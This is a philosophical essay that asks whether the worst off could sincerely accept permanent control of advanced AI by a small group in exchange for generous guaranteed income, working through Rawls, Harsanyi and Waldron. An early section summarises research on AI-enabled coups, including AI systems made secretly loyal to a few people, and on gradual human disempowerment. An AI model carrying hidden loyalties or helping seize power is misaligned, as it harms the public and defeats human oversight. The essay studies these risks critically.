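# Could the worst off keep an agreement that leaves control of advanced AI permanently to a few? Rawls's strains of commitment applied

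## What is the arrangement, and what would agreeing to it mean?

Concentrated control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is an arrangement in which a small group, the controllers, decides how to build and use the most capable AI systems. Nobody else has a say, meaning a share in the power to make or overrule these decisions or to replace the controllers. In the version considered here, the controllers also promise to pay everyone else a generous guaranteed income out of what AI produces. The arrangement has no end date, and no election ever reopens it.

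John Rawls (1921–2002), the American philosopher whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) revived the social-contract tradition, held that nobody can agree in good faith to principles of justice that they might be unable to honour. Good faith requires both an intention to keep the agreement and a reasonable belief that one will be able to. "Strains of commitment" was his name for the difficulty people would have in honouring agreed principles from the worst position those principles allow. He used the idea against utilitarianism, the view that society should produce as much well-being as possible, in total or on average. Applying his test to the AI arrangement means asking whether the people at the bottom could keep their side of it, but it is not obvious who those people are.

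### Why people take the arrangement seriously

A few companies already own most of the hardware behind AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The figure is an estimate because the data leave out some owners. Epoch AI also tracks five developers of leading models: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Google and Meta are on both lists, but OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies.

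By another estimate from Epoch AI, OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the leading developers combined probably used less than half, though their share may grow much larger within a few years. These figures also don't measure control in the sense defined above, because competing companies that answer to shareholders, courts and legislatures are very different from a group that nobody can overrule. But they do show how few organisations a group would have to command or capture to gain that kind of control.

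Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe how someone might do that on purpose. People who seize power have always needed helpers, especially soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that could do the same work would remove this check. The paper raises three concerns: leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves, developers could hide loyalties inside a system, and a handful of people could have exclusive use of the strongest capabilities in fields such as strategy and hacking. A head of state or the executives of a leading AI company could be in a position to seize power this way.

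*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people might lose influence without anyone plotting to take it from them. Governments and markets now serve people reasonably well, it argues, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on people for labour, taxes and cooperation, and so have to keep them fairly healthy, educated and content. AI that does the work more cheaply weakens both people's control over the institutions and the institutions' dependence on people. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to develop its citizens' skills or grant them representation. An automated security force has no officers who might refuse an order, and a government that can predict unrest can break it up before it becomes a threat. The paper's existing example is rentier states,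 which live on oil revenue or similar income and can be less responsive to citizens whose taxes they do not need.

One of their scenarios, which they call relative disempowerment, comes close to the arrangement described above. People keep considerable wealth through capital ownership, government redistribution or a universal basic income, and the economy grows. Crime may fall and public services may improve. Elections may continue but decide less and less. The difference is that influence in this scenario gradually shifts to AI systems and to institutions that nobody fully controls, whereas under concentrated control identifiable people hold it. This matters for a theory about agreements because an agreement needs parties who can make promises.

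*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including the one described by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress in AI. If progress stalled while states still needed human workers and soldiers, the mechanism would stall as well. That is a fair point about likelihood, but it leaves open whether people could accept the society that would result.

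### Sharing the money and sharing the decision

The payments half of the arrangement is now part of ordinary political debate. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) includes a Public Wealth Fund among ideas that the company calls early and exploratory. In the passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", including people who own no shares. The proceeds would go directly to citizens, according to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI. OpenAI leaves it to policymakers and AI companies to work out where the fund's starting capital would come from.

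This fund would give citizens a financial interest. OpenAI asked for views on its policy ideas and reports that it received more than 400 responses before it closed the inbox. It also says that others should choose among those ideas "through the democratic process", so it is not proposing to do away with politics. Still, the inbox illustrates consultation without a say, because respondents could give reasons but the company decides what to do with them.

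Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has a more definite scheme, which Hill and Menke describe and criticise in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* ("The sovereign fund the United States needs"). Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) would each give the US government a 5% stake, worth about $800 billion in all. The fund would run down over time. Hill and Menke estimate that it would raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years if the government sold a tenth of the shares each year and the rest grew by 10% annually. Divided among about 340 million Americans, that is roughly $400 a person per year, which would be a small guaranteed income.

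Two pledges from the autumn of 2026 are smaller still. Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to what Mint's *Safety net cue* calls a "public benefit fund" for problems that AI causes. TechRadar's *AI companies don't know how to fix the problems they're creating* values the shares at about $50 billion if the company goes public at a trillion-dollar valuation. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, said he would give one SpaceX share, worth about $150, to every child in America. TechRadar complains partly about scale and partly about who will control Anthropic's fund and decide where the money goes. Even a good answer would settle only who controls the fund, not who controls AI.

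Senator Bernie Sanders's bill differs in kind from all of these. His office announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026 in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill would give the public half of the largest American AI companies through a one-time 50% tax that the companies would pay in stock. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, also from his office, Sanders argues for it on the grounds that the returns would go to the public and that the federal government would hold voting shares and equal representation on each company's board, enough "to block decisions that hurt our citizens". According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, a seven-person independent commission would manage the fund and cast the votes, and the president would nominate its members for the Senate to confirm. Citizens would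 therefore influence decisions about AI indirectly, through an elected president, an elected Senate, a commission and a boardroom. Their influence would be weak, but they would have a say in the strict sense, because voters could replace the people who choose the commissioners.

All of these proposers assume that elections will continue, and none is asking for concentrated control. Their plans matter here because people can receive money without having a say in how AI is controlled, and several of the plans offer only the money. A society could adopt a far more generous version of one of these plans and still lose control, by either of the routes sketched above, of the technology that funds it.

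### Two societies

Two imaginary societies illustrate the choice. In Society A, everyone has an equal say in the control of AI, and the worst-off people have an income of 40. In Society B, a small group controls AI, and everyone else has a guaranteed income of 120 but no say, now or later.

The numbers are invented, and nothing in the proposals above suggests payments on the scale of Society B. They were chosen to give concentrated control a strong case. For the same reason, suppose that the controllers keep their promise and leave people free to worship, travel, marry and speak as they like. Suppose also that 40 is enough for a modest but decent life, so that nobody in Society A would need to give up a vote in order to eat. Society B might be so much richer because a small group makes decisions faster or avoids a wasteful race, but the reason does not matter yet.

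In Society B, the controllers may be extremely rich, but the poorest person outside their group has three times what the poorest person in Society A has. Society B is designed this way to avoid the usual complaint against rule by a few, which is that they enrich themselves and leave the rest poor. Someone who cared only about the incomes of the poor would have to prefer B.

### What Rawls means by an agreement

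Rawls's agreement is hypothetical: in an imagined situation he calls the original position, representatives called the parties choose principles of justice without knowing whose place in society they will occupy. They know many general facts about economics, psychology and politics but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, no particular facts about themselves, including their class, wealth, talents, religion and moral outlook. They don't even know the history of the society they are choosing for. Each party acts as a trustee for one person and may not sacrifice that person's interests to accommodate the other trustees. The principles they choose are to govern their relations permanently.

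The parties choose from a given list of principles rather than from a set of societies, so they can consider Society B only through a principle that permits it, such as "raise the lowest income as high as it will go, whoever ends up in control". To agree to the arrangement, in Rawls's sense, is to accept such a principle as the permanent basis of society without knowing whether one will be a controller or someone living on the payments.

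The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody. Even if I would have sold you my house last week if you had asked, you still do not own it. Rawls accepted that the original position creates no new obligations. He described it as a way of working out what people already think, since they accept on reflection the conditions he builds into it, such as not favoring one's own class or religion. If the parties could not agree to a principle that allows Society B, that would show that B conflicts with convictions about freedom and equality that many of its defenders presumably share.

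Many real people might say yes if asked whether they would take the payments, but Rawls had a reason to give such answers little weight, drawn from the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke. Locke imagined free and equal people leaving a state of nature by consent, each with full knowledge of their own circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, all the women, and all the men without enough property, could then rationally sign away their equal political rights to gain the benefits of living under a government. The result, which Society B closely resembles, is what Rawls calls a class state, in which a small group of propertied men vote, hold office and govern everyone else.

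Rawls objected to the unfair conditions under which Locke's contractors bargained, not to their reasoning. Those with wealth and standing could exploit what he calls their threat advantage, because they had less to lose if the talks failed. The controllers of advanced AI would have a greater threat advantage than any landowner had. People who would otherwise receive nothing from an automated economy might well sign for 120, and might even sign for 12. Ignorance of one's own place removes this pressure, so Rawls puts the question to the parties, who don't know their place, rather than to people who already depend on the controllers.

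The parties also feel no envy, which favours Society B. Each wants as much as possible, in absolute terms, for the person it represents, and does not mind if others get more. The parties therefore do not object to the controllers' riches as such. On income alone, they prefer 120 to 40. Anyone who thinks the parties would reject Society B has to name something other than income that its people lack.

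### What the parties want

In Rawls's account, the parties want what he calls primary goods, the things people need to pursue almost any plan of life. These are rights, liberties, opportunities, powers, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect.

Rawls uses "powers" to mean the authority that goes with offices and positions of responsibility, such as a judge's authority to rule on a case, and not a general ability to get one's way. The social bases of self-respect are features of institutions that let people feel confident that others respect them and that their aims are worth pursuing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the most important of these in a democratic society are the conditions of equal citizenship: equal political rights and fair opportunity, together with personal independence and enough material means to support it. Society B supplies abundant material means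 but takes the political rights away. We can't tell from the list alone how much this damages self-respect, because the social bases depend on history and culture, according to the same source.

A person with no interest in politics might reply that a say is useless to her and that she would prefer the 120. Rawls faced a similar objection. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, he first described primary goods as useful whatever a person's plan of life, and philosophers answered with plans for which one or another of the goods was useless. Rawls later argued that people have a fundamental interest in two capacities: to form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life, and to act from a sense of justice. Primary goods are what they need to develop and use those capacities. On this view, the woman who ignores politics still has a reason to want political rights,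 because she may change her mind about what matters to her, and because acting justly towards others may sometimes require her to do something about how they are governed. It is harder to say whether that reason is worth 80 units of income to her.

Rawls assumes that goods are moderately scarce. In an economy that pays everyone 120, food and housing may no longer be scarce, but control over AI would be, so the exercise still applies. If one group has the final decision about AI, everyone else is without it, however much the economy produces.

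### The two principles and their order

Rawls argued that the parties would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, including freedom of conscience and speech and the political liberties to vote and hold office. The second allows inequalities only on two conditions. Positions of advantage must be open to all under fair equality of opportunity, which requires more than the absence of legal barriers. People with similar talent and motivation should have similar chances, whatever class they come from. Inequalities in income, wealth and position must also work to the greatest benefit of the worst off. Rawls calls this condition the difference principle.

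Rawls ranks these principles. The first comes before the second, and within the second, fair opportunity comes before the difference principle. A society must satisfy the earlier requirement before it may consider the later one, so no gain in income, however large, can justify unequal basic liberties. Rawls calls this the priority of liberty. He limits it to societies where conditions let people use their liberties effectively, which would seem to include a society whose poorest members live modestly but decently.

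Society B fails the first principle because only the controllers have political liberties with any real effect. It also fails fair equality of opportunity, since the most powerful positions are closed to everyone who does not already hold one. It satisfies the difference principle only if that principle is read as a rule about income. On that reading, if no form of shared control could pay the poorest more than 120, the gap between them and the controllers works to their advantage. But the other two requirements take priority, so satisfying the difference principle cannot make up for failing them.

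A defender of Society B need not accept the verdict, because it follows from the priority of liberty, which she disputes. She may ask why the parties should adopt a ranking that would cost the poorest person two-thirds of the income on offer. Replying that Rawls's principles demand it would be circular, because the parties have not chosen those principles yet. They need reasons to prefer those principles to a rule that would allow Society B. The strains of commitment are among the reasons Rawls gives. The parties consider these strains while comparing the options, so the strains can count against Society B without presupposing that liberty comes first.

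### Who the worst off are

The test concerns the worst position that a principle allows. Rawls generally identifies the worst off by income and wealth. He can do so because his first principle has already made the basic liberties equal, which leaves income as the main thing that varies. In Society B the liberties are unequal, and the people with the least income are not the people with the least liberty.

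| Measure | Worst off in Society A | Worst off in Society B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | People with 40 | People who live on the payments alone, with 120 |
| Political power | Nobody, since everyone has an equal say | Everyone except the controllers |

A landlord in Society B who collects rents on top of her guaranteed payments is well above the bottom by income, but she has no more political power than her poorest tenant. Neither can vote the controllers out or hope to become one of them, and her money doesn't change that. The tenant is at the bottom by both measures, because he also lives entirely on what the controllers pay and has no way to change the terms. His position is the one to examine because the arrangement is hardest to keep there, though anything that troubles him about having no say should trouble her too.

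The second measure, political power, also changes the size of the worst-off group. If there were a thousand controllers in a world of eight billion people, only about one person in eight million would be outside that group. Rawls's case against utilitarianism concerned people who might have to accept less so that others, possibly most others, could have more. In Society B, nearly everyone gives up the same thing, and the controllers compensate them for it.

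## How did Rawls's argument count against utilitarianism, and does it succeed?

Rawls aimed the argument mainly at the principle of average utility, a form of utilitarianism that sets no limit on how badly one person may fare if others gain enough. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron points out in *The strains of commitment* (2015) that utilitarians have no basic rule that each individual's burden must be tolerable. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), Rawls gives an example well short of slavery, in which a large majority might gain from restricting the political liberties and religious freedom of a small, weak minority. He believed that the principle would allow or even require such restrictions in some realistic conditions. Utilitarians may deny this, and he lists the claim among the controversial parts of his case.

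### The steps

Rawls first makes the argument in section 29 of *A Theory of Justice* and spells it out more fully in section 29.3 of the later book. It runs roughly as follows.

1. The parties make an agreement, which is more than each of them separately picking the same option. An agreement requires good faith.
2. The person a party represents might end up in any position the principles allow. Each party must therefore be confident that its person could keep the agreement even in the worst one.
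3. The agreement is final. Nobody gets a second chance, and keeping the agreement means applying the principles willingly over a complete life.
4. People can therefore agree to fewer things than they can rationally choose. Someone who merely chooses a gamble can plan to recover if it goes badly, but someone who has agreed to live with the result cannot.
5. If one conception of justice could put people in positions they could not accept, and another gives everyone institutions they can honour wherever they end up, the parties must agree to the one that everyone can honour.
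6. Average utility can put people in unacceptable positions, and Rawls's two principles do not. The parties must therefore prefer the two principles.

Rawls's argument depends mostly on the difference between choosing and agreeing. Suppose a cook puts all her savings into a restaurant. The odds are good, and if the business fails she can go back to working in someone else's kitchen, bargain with her creditors and perhaps declare bankruptcy. The gamble is sensible, partly because she can limit the damage. Now suppose the investors also want her to promise that if the restaurant fails, she will work for them unpaid for the rest of her life, never try to get out of it, and sincerely regard the terms as fair. She might still like the odds, but she cannot honestly make that promise, because she knows that after a few years she would be looking for a way out.

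A gambler can choose average utility hoping to be among the winners and meaning to resist the principle if he isn't, but he cannot promise the others that he will live by it. Rawls also leaves him no excuse for breaking such a promise. He cannot complain that the original position treated his representative unfairly. He also cannot claim ignorance or surprise, because the parties know that the principle could lead to positions like his and have to take that into account.

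In the passage that Waldron quotes from *A Theory of Justice*, the parties must be able to honour the agreement "even should the worst possibilities prove to be the case". One might object that this is too strict, since people often make promises in good faith despite a small chance of failing to keep them, as couples do when they marry. If average utility would make life unbearable for only one person in a thousand, each party might seem entitled to assume that the person it represents will be fine. But an insurer that sells earthquake cover without the money to pay claims acts in bad faith even where earthquakes are rare, because its promise is about what happens after an earthquake. Agreeing to principles of justice likewise includes agreeing to carry the burdens they attach to one's position, even if that position turns out to be a bad one. The risk is also small only for each person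 individually. In a society of a million people, a thousand would certainly be in the unbearable position, and the parties would know beforehand that those thousand would not keep the agreement.

The argument is comparative, so it needs an acceptable alternative to utilitarianism. Rawls concedes in a note that if there were none, nobody could agree to anything in good faith and the original position would be badly posed.

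### What keeping the agreement involves

On Rawls's account, people must affirm principles of justice in thought as well as conduct to honour them. In section 38.3, he explains "affirm" by describing two ways people react when the strains of commitment are excessive.

People under hostile strain become sullen and resentful. They see themselves as oppressed, reject society's conception of justice, and are ready to protest violently when the occasion arises. In the milder form, withdrawal, they retreat into their own social world, feel left out and grow cynical. They do not rebel, but they cannot regard society's principles as their own. A man who obeys the law and pays his taxes but thinks all official talk of fairness is a joke has not kept the agreement in Rawls's sense.

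This is a demanding standard. Plenty of people in decent democracies feel left out and cynical, and few of us conclude that nobody could sincerely agree to their constitutions. But Rawls does not need the milder form, withdrawal, to argue against plain average utility. A minority that loses its vote and its freedom of worship so that others can be better off has good reason to be openly hostile. Withdrawal matters when he turns to restricted utility, the rule of maximising average well-being once a society has secured equal liberties, fair opportunity and a social minimum (for which he borrows an idea of Waldron's). It also matters for Society B, where nobody is poor and the controllers leave people's private lives alone.

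Principles that strain people too much have two faults, according to *Strains of commitment* (2015), an entry in a reference work on Rawls edited by Jon Mandle and David Reidy. The first is bad faith, because people who endorse standards they are unlikely to meet show too little commitment to treating others justly. The second is that people who grow up under such principles will not come to support them for good reasons, so any stability will come largely from coercion, alienation and false consciousness (roughly, people's mistaken beliefs about their own situation). A government with efficient enough police might therefore last for centuries and still fail the test, which concerns why people go along with the arrangement as well as whether they do.

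### Maximin

Many readers know Rawls's case against utilitarianism as an argument from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome. Rawls thought the rule sensible when people have little basis for estimating probabilities, can be sure of a satisfactory result by following it, and risk something intolerable if they don't. By the time of *Justice as Fairness*, he gave the point about probabilities only a minor role and called maximin a useful heuristic that the parties don't strictly need.

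The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, attacked the maximin rule with an everyday example. A New Yorker can take a tedious, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago, but he would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. Maximin requires him to stay in New York, however small the danger and however much he wants the better job. Harsanyi adds that anyone who lived by the rule could never cross a street.

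Rawls agreed that maximin is a poor guide in general, so the example is weak evidence against him. Harsanyi's stronger claim is that nobody can avoid using probabilities. If someone is offered a free choice between $100 if a candidate wins and $100 if the candidate loses, she acts as if the result she bets on is at least as likely as the other. On this view, people who follow maximin also estimate probabilities, but badly, because they act as if the worst outcome were almost certain.

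Rawls answered that probabilities need some basis in fact, which the parties lack. They know that conditions in their society make constitutional government possible, but not whether its culture and traditions favour such a government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the parties choose only once, so they can't make up a loss in later rounds, and that even people who enjoy risk have reason to protect their future freedom to take risks. The outline in Rawls's *Reply to Alexander and Musgrave* (1974) lists risk aversion as a consequence of the theory, not an assumption.

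Waldron calls the maximin argument precarious and says that most commentators think poorly of it. In his view, Rawls at worst simply stipulates that the parties are averse to risk, which begs the question, and at best relies on disputed claims about how to reason when a single bet fixes one's whole life. But Waldron also says that the argument from the strains of commitment works independently of maximin. I think this is right, because whether a promise is sincere does not depend on how one ought to gamble. The parties could be unable to promise sincerely even if they knew the exact odds and found them excellent.

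Rawls does not sharply separate the argument from the strains of commitment from the argument for maximin. He introduces the strains as a further consideration under one of maximin's conditions, that the rejected options have intolerable outcomes. Both arguments need the principle of average utility to have such outcomes, but the maximin argument also needs a rule about risk.

### A good gamble and a bad promise

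In Harsanyi's version of the original position, a person judges a society as if she had an equal chance of occupying each place in it. She prefers the society with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. With *n* people, each place has a probability of 1/*n*, so her expected utility equals the society's average utility.

Suppose a society has ten people whose well-being we can measure and compare. Under the principle of average utility, one person would lose her vote and have her religion banned, because the other nine would gain a good deal from it. Rawls's two principles would give all ten the same liberties but leave nine of them less well off.

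| Arrangement | Each of the nine | Tenth person | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unequal liberties, ignoring strain | 90 | 20 | 83 |
| Unequal liberties, counting strain | 85 | 0 | 76.5 |
| Two principles | 70 | 60 | 69 |

In the middle row, the tenth person loses 20 units through her bitterness, and the others lose 5 each because they pay for more police and live less securely. The gamble still has the higher expected value, 76.5 against 69. Taking a nine-in-ten chance of 85 is not obviously foolish.

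Now each of the ten has to promise the others: "If I turn out to be the tenth person, I will accept the ban on my religion as just, and I will uphold it for the rest of my life." They know enough about human psychology to see that they could not keep this promise. The tenth person's score fell from 20 to 0 because she is bitter about the arrangement, so a utilitarian who relies on the 0 has already assumed that she will not affirm it. Making the others richer would not help. If each of the nine had 1,000, the average would rise to 900 and the gamble would look very attractive, but she would be no better able to keep her promise.

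A small change to the example shows how this argument differs from maximin. Suppose a different rule leaves everyone's liberties equal and gives nine people 90 and the tenth 55. Maximin still favours the two principles, because they give the worst-off person 60. The strains of commitment give no reason to reject the new rule if someone at 55 could honestly endorse it. Rawls might doubt that she could, but that depends on what people are like as well as on the numbers.

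The two principles have to pass the same test, and they also leave some people with less than they could have had. Nine people get 70 instead of 85. Harsanyi argues that if the original position had been a real event, everyone except the worst-off person could complain that an ancestor's vote to put the worst off first had deprived them of, for example, a life-saving drug or a higher education. Rawls accepts that the better off are the most likely to be discontented under his principles, but he thinks they have less to bear. They keep their liberties, and they can benefit from their talents and positions as long as this also helps those with least. Average utility can require people who are already worse off to accept poorer prospects throughout their lives so that others can have still more. To accept that, they would have to identify strongly with the interests of people better off than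 themselves, and Rawls considers this a much weaker motive than the tendency to return good for good.

This seems right about the nine people in the example, who lose some comfort but keep everything that protects their way of life. It is less convincing about Harsanyi's patient who goes without the drug. Some better-off people might find it very hard to endorse a strict priority for the worst off.

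In section 31.4, Rawls discusses a related problem raised by the economists Howe and Roemer. They modelled the original position as a game in which people who have learned their places can leave and hold a new lottery. If people are neutral about risk, everyone with a below-average income wants to leave, since a new lottery offers them the average. The tenth person would leave even under the two principles, because an expected 69 is better than 60. Howe and Roemer concluded that the two principles require people who are extremely averse to risk. Rawls replied that people whose fundamental interests are already secure have no wish to leave, and that it is rational for them to stay. His reply depends on those interests being different in kind from the other things people want.

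### Strain as one more cost

A utilitarian may think the middle row of the table has dealt with the problem. Strain makes people unhappy, disrupts cooperation and costs money to contain, so it already belongs in the calculation. Harsanyi makes a similar argument about moral duty, though not about Rawls's strains. Critics had complained that utilitarianism turns heroic self-sacrifice into an ordinary obligation. Harsanyi answered that people attach considerable value to being free of very burdensome obligations, so a less demanding moral code would produce more well-being. By the same reasoning, a sensible utilitarian would avoid many of the arrangements Rawls feared, because they would cause too much bitterness.

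This may greatly shrink the disagreement in practice. If strain lowers utility enough, average utility and the two principles lead to the same choice. If it doesn't, as in the example, the utilitarian regrets the strain but accepts it for the sake of the gains. But although counting the strain lowered the average from 83 to 76.5, it did not make the promise sincere. For Rawls, people must be able to keep an agreement in order to make it at all, however much others would benefit.

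The utilitarian can go further and count the loss of liberty as a much larger loss of utility. Rawls considers this suggestion in section 31.3 and credits it to the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Everyone's utility curve would bend sharply at the level that the two principles guarantee. Further gains above that level would add little, while utility would drop steeply below it, where people lose basic liberties. Parties who maximised average utility on such a curve would choose the two principles, so perhaps the argument was utilitarian all along.

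In the example, this requires the tenth person's position to count as less than −75. At −75, the total is 9 × 85 − 75 = 690 and the average is 69, the same as under the two principles, so any lower figure makes the average higher under the two principles.

Rawls does not mind calling this a utility function, but he says that he constructed it from the fundamental interests of citizens, seen as free and equal people, rather than from what people happen to prefer. He says any conception of justice could be expressed as maximising some suitably adjusted function, so we can't infer anything about the content of his from the fact that it can be expressed this way. Someone who puts the tenth person's misery at −75 or worse has already decided that the nine people's gains cannot outweigh her religious freedom, since nobody has measured her misery. If utilitarians can reach the same principles by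 their own reasoning, Rawls welcomes the support.

I think this reply works, but it makes the argument less neutral than it first seems, because it relies on a view of what people are and which interests they cannot trade. Rawls says that if the defender of average utility denies that some things are not negotiable, they have reached an impasse, at least for the moment. He says much the same about anyone who believes that every interest can be traded for enough of something else. The argument therefore shows people who already think of themselves as free and equal that they could not sincerely agree to the principle of average utility, but it does not refute a determined utilitarian.

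His best example is religion. The person a party represents may belong to a minority faith, and Rawls says that a party that risked her freedom of worship for the chance of greater advantages would show that it did not understand what religious conviction is. He calls this a remark and not an argument, but many people without any religion will find it persuasive. The same case is harder to make for the vote, because devout people have gone to prison for refusing to give up their worship, whereas many citizens who could vote never bother to. Society B protects religion and takes away only a say, so its defenders can accept everything Rawls says about conscience.

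### Whether the parties agree to anything

A different objection is that the original position contains no agreement. If so, nobody there makes a promise or can be in bad faith. In *Contracts and Choices* (1980), Jean Hampton argued that a contractual agreement on the two principles neither does nor should take place in the original position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar objection to David Gauthier. The parties have the same information and motives, and none of them knows what it has to offer or to gain. They therefore have nothing to bargain over, and the apparent contract is one person's rational choice, repeated. Harsanyi's version of the original position is explicitly a choice by one person, who forms a moral preference and promises nothing to anyone.

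Samuel Freeman, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, replies that not every contract is a bargain. People who marry, or who found a religious or charitable association, commit themselves to a shared purpose. The settlers who signed the Mayflower Compact in 1620 pledged to form a political body and make just and equal laws. Rawls's parties exchange commitments in the same way, each binding itself to the principles on condition that the others do. The commitment is final, and once the principles are part of society's institutions there is no legal way out of it.

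Freeman's reply explains how identical parties can make an agreement, but Hampton might still ask what the agreement adds. One person choosing permanent rules for herself would also want to know whether she could live with them. But she can release herself from a resolution she regrets, whereas a promise to other people binds her until they release her. Being bound in this way prevents the gambler from planning to back out if he loses. If the parties in the original position make only a choice, not an agreement, there is nothing wrong with his plan and the argument loses its special force against him.

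Rawls has a second defence because his argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, in effect involves two social contracts. The parties' agreement is modelled on another one, among the citizens of a society in which everyone accepts the same principles and knows that the others do. These citizens differ from one another and know their jobs, incomes and religions and who has power over them. The principles have to be acceptable to each of them.

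Someone who agrees with Hampton about the parties could therefore leave them out and put the question directly to the citizens. In Society B, the question is whether the tenant, who lives on the guaranteed payments and has no say, can affirm the principle that put him in that position. The controllers can answer that he himself receives 120. The nine people in the example had no such answer, because the tenth bore her loss for the benefit of others.

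## Would generous guaranteed payments be enough?

The best argument for Society B is the tenant's income. With 120 he can eat well, see a doctor and give his children a good start. If an agreement becomes impossible to keep only when it leaves people desperate, he should find this one easy to keep.

Jeremy Waldron provided the philosophical support for this view in *John Rawls and the Social Minimum* (1986), although he was writing about poverty, not AI or rule by a few. He agreed with Rawls that nobody can sincerely promise to uphold principles that might leave them destitute. He thought it was normal human behaviour for people in desperate need to take what they lack, by force if necessary. But once everyone has enough for a decent life, he argued, the strains of commitment give no further reason to improve the position of the worst off. They therefore support a social minimum, a level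 of income and services below which no one may fall, but not the difference principle.

Pomona College's *What About a Social Minimum?*, a set of lecture notes on the article, explains that when the rich get richer, a society committed to the difference principle has to redistribute to the poor. A society committed to Waldron's minimum can let the gap grow, as long as it makes sure the poor still have what they need.

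In *Socioeconomic Rights and Theories of Justice* (2011), Waldron reports that many critics find it incredible that the parties would care so much about the worst-off group whatever its circumstances. If everyone lives in great luxury, it seems odd to keep favouring those with the least when this means less luxury overall. The parties don't know how rich their society is, but they could agree that inequalities must benefit the worst off when that group is below a specified standard of living, and might not have to when it is above. The tenant, at 120, is presumably far above any level the parties would specify.

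### What Rawls conceded

Rawls came to accept part of this. In *Justice as Fairness*, he compares his two principles first with plain average utility and then with restricted utility, which he considers their strongest rival. In the second comparison, both sides include equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity, so only the difference principle is in dispute.

Suppose a society has two groups of equal size and four possible tax systems. Everyone has the same liberties under all four, and income stands in for well-being.

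| Tax system | Less advantaged | More advantaged | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete levelling | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| High taxes | 60 | 90 | 75 |
| Lower taxes | 50 | 130 | 90 |
| Lowest taxes | 20 | 170 | 95 |

Plain average utility selects the lowest taxes. If the social minimum is 35, restricted utility rules that system out and selects lower taxes. The difference principle selects high taxes because they give the less advantaged 60, more than any other system does.

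Under restricted utility, nobody is destitute or loses a liberty, so Rawls can't repeat his argument against plain average utility. In *A Theory of Justice*, he had objected to restricted utility because he suspected that people who adjust the minimum until it seems right are following the difference principle without noticing. Waldron answered that the minimum can be set independently, by the basic needs people must meet to live decently. In note 47 of the later book, Rawls accepts this answer and says that his earlier claim was mistaken and his argument needs revising. In the main text, he also grants that such a minimum will prevent hostile strain, so people with 50 will not be miserable enough to rebel.

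Rawls does not grant that the minimum prevents withdrawal, since people may have enough to live on and still feel that the rules have little to do with them. He argues that to see themselves as full members of society, they need a minimum that is based on reciprocity, whatever it provides beyond essential needs. Reciprocity here means that people gain from shared institutions on terms that also benefit those who gain least and are acceptable to them.

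Rawls measures this from an equal division. In the example, moving from complete levelling to high taxes raises both groups' incomes. Lowering taxes from there gives the more advantaged another 40, but the less advantaged lose 10. Rawls calls the range where one group can gain only at the other's expense the conflict segment, and he describes the difference principle as an agreement not to enter it.

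Rawls's point is more about the reason for the minimum than its size. He allows that the two kinds of minimum might be close in practice. Suppose both were 55. Under the difference principle, someone with 55 could say that no other arrangement would have left people in her position with more. Under restricted utility, she could say only that 55 is enough to live on, and that society would have paid her less if that had raised the average without taking her below the minimum.

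This argument is weaker than the one about liberty. Rawls thinks the balance of reasons favours the difference principle, but he calls the result less clear and decisive than in the first comparison, and he acknowledges that he has not shown his reciprocity condition to be the only suitable one. A person with 50, a vote and a good school nearby might dislike the tax system without feeling any less a member of society. Whether she withdraws is partly a psychological question, and Rawls offers a plausible guess but no evidence.

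### Income in Society B

If Waldron is right about what people need, Society B provides it many times over. The minimum may rise with a society's wealth, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Minimum* defines it as the resources a person needs for a minimally decent life in their own society, and cites the economist Amartya Sen on why the cost varies. Having friends round or following conversations costs more where most people have cars and televisions. Self-respect may also depend on living roughly as one's fellow citizens do. But nearly everybody in Society B lives outside the controllers' group, and nobody has less than 120. The tenant's neighbours may well live much as he does, so he has little reason to be ashamed of his clothes.

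The value of a guaranteed payment also depends on prices. The Pomona notes record a student's point that the rich can bid up the cost of food and housing, so the poor must spend more to meet the same needs. A thousand controllers would add little to the demand for food, but their data centres could compete with everyone else for land and electricity. The figure of 120 therefore has to measure what the tenant can buy at the resulting prices.

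On income alone, Society B could also pass the difference principle, which may seem a harder test than Waldron's minimum. Rawls objects to restricted utility because some people accept less so that those who already have more can gain. Moving from Society A to Society B doesn't require this sacrifice of income, since the poorest go from 40 to 120. On this point, a defender of Society B is therefore in a stronger position than a defender of restricted utility.

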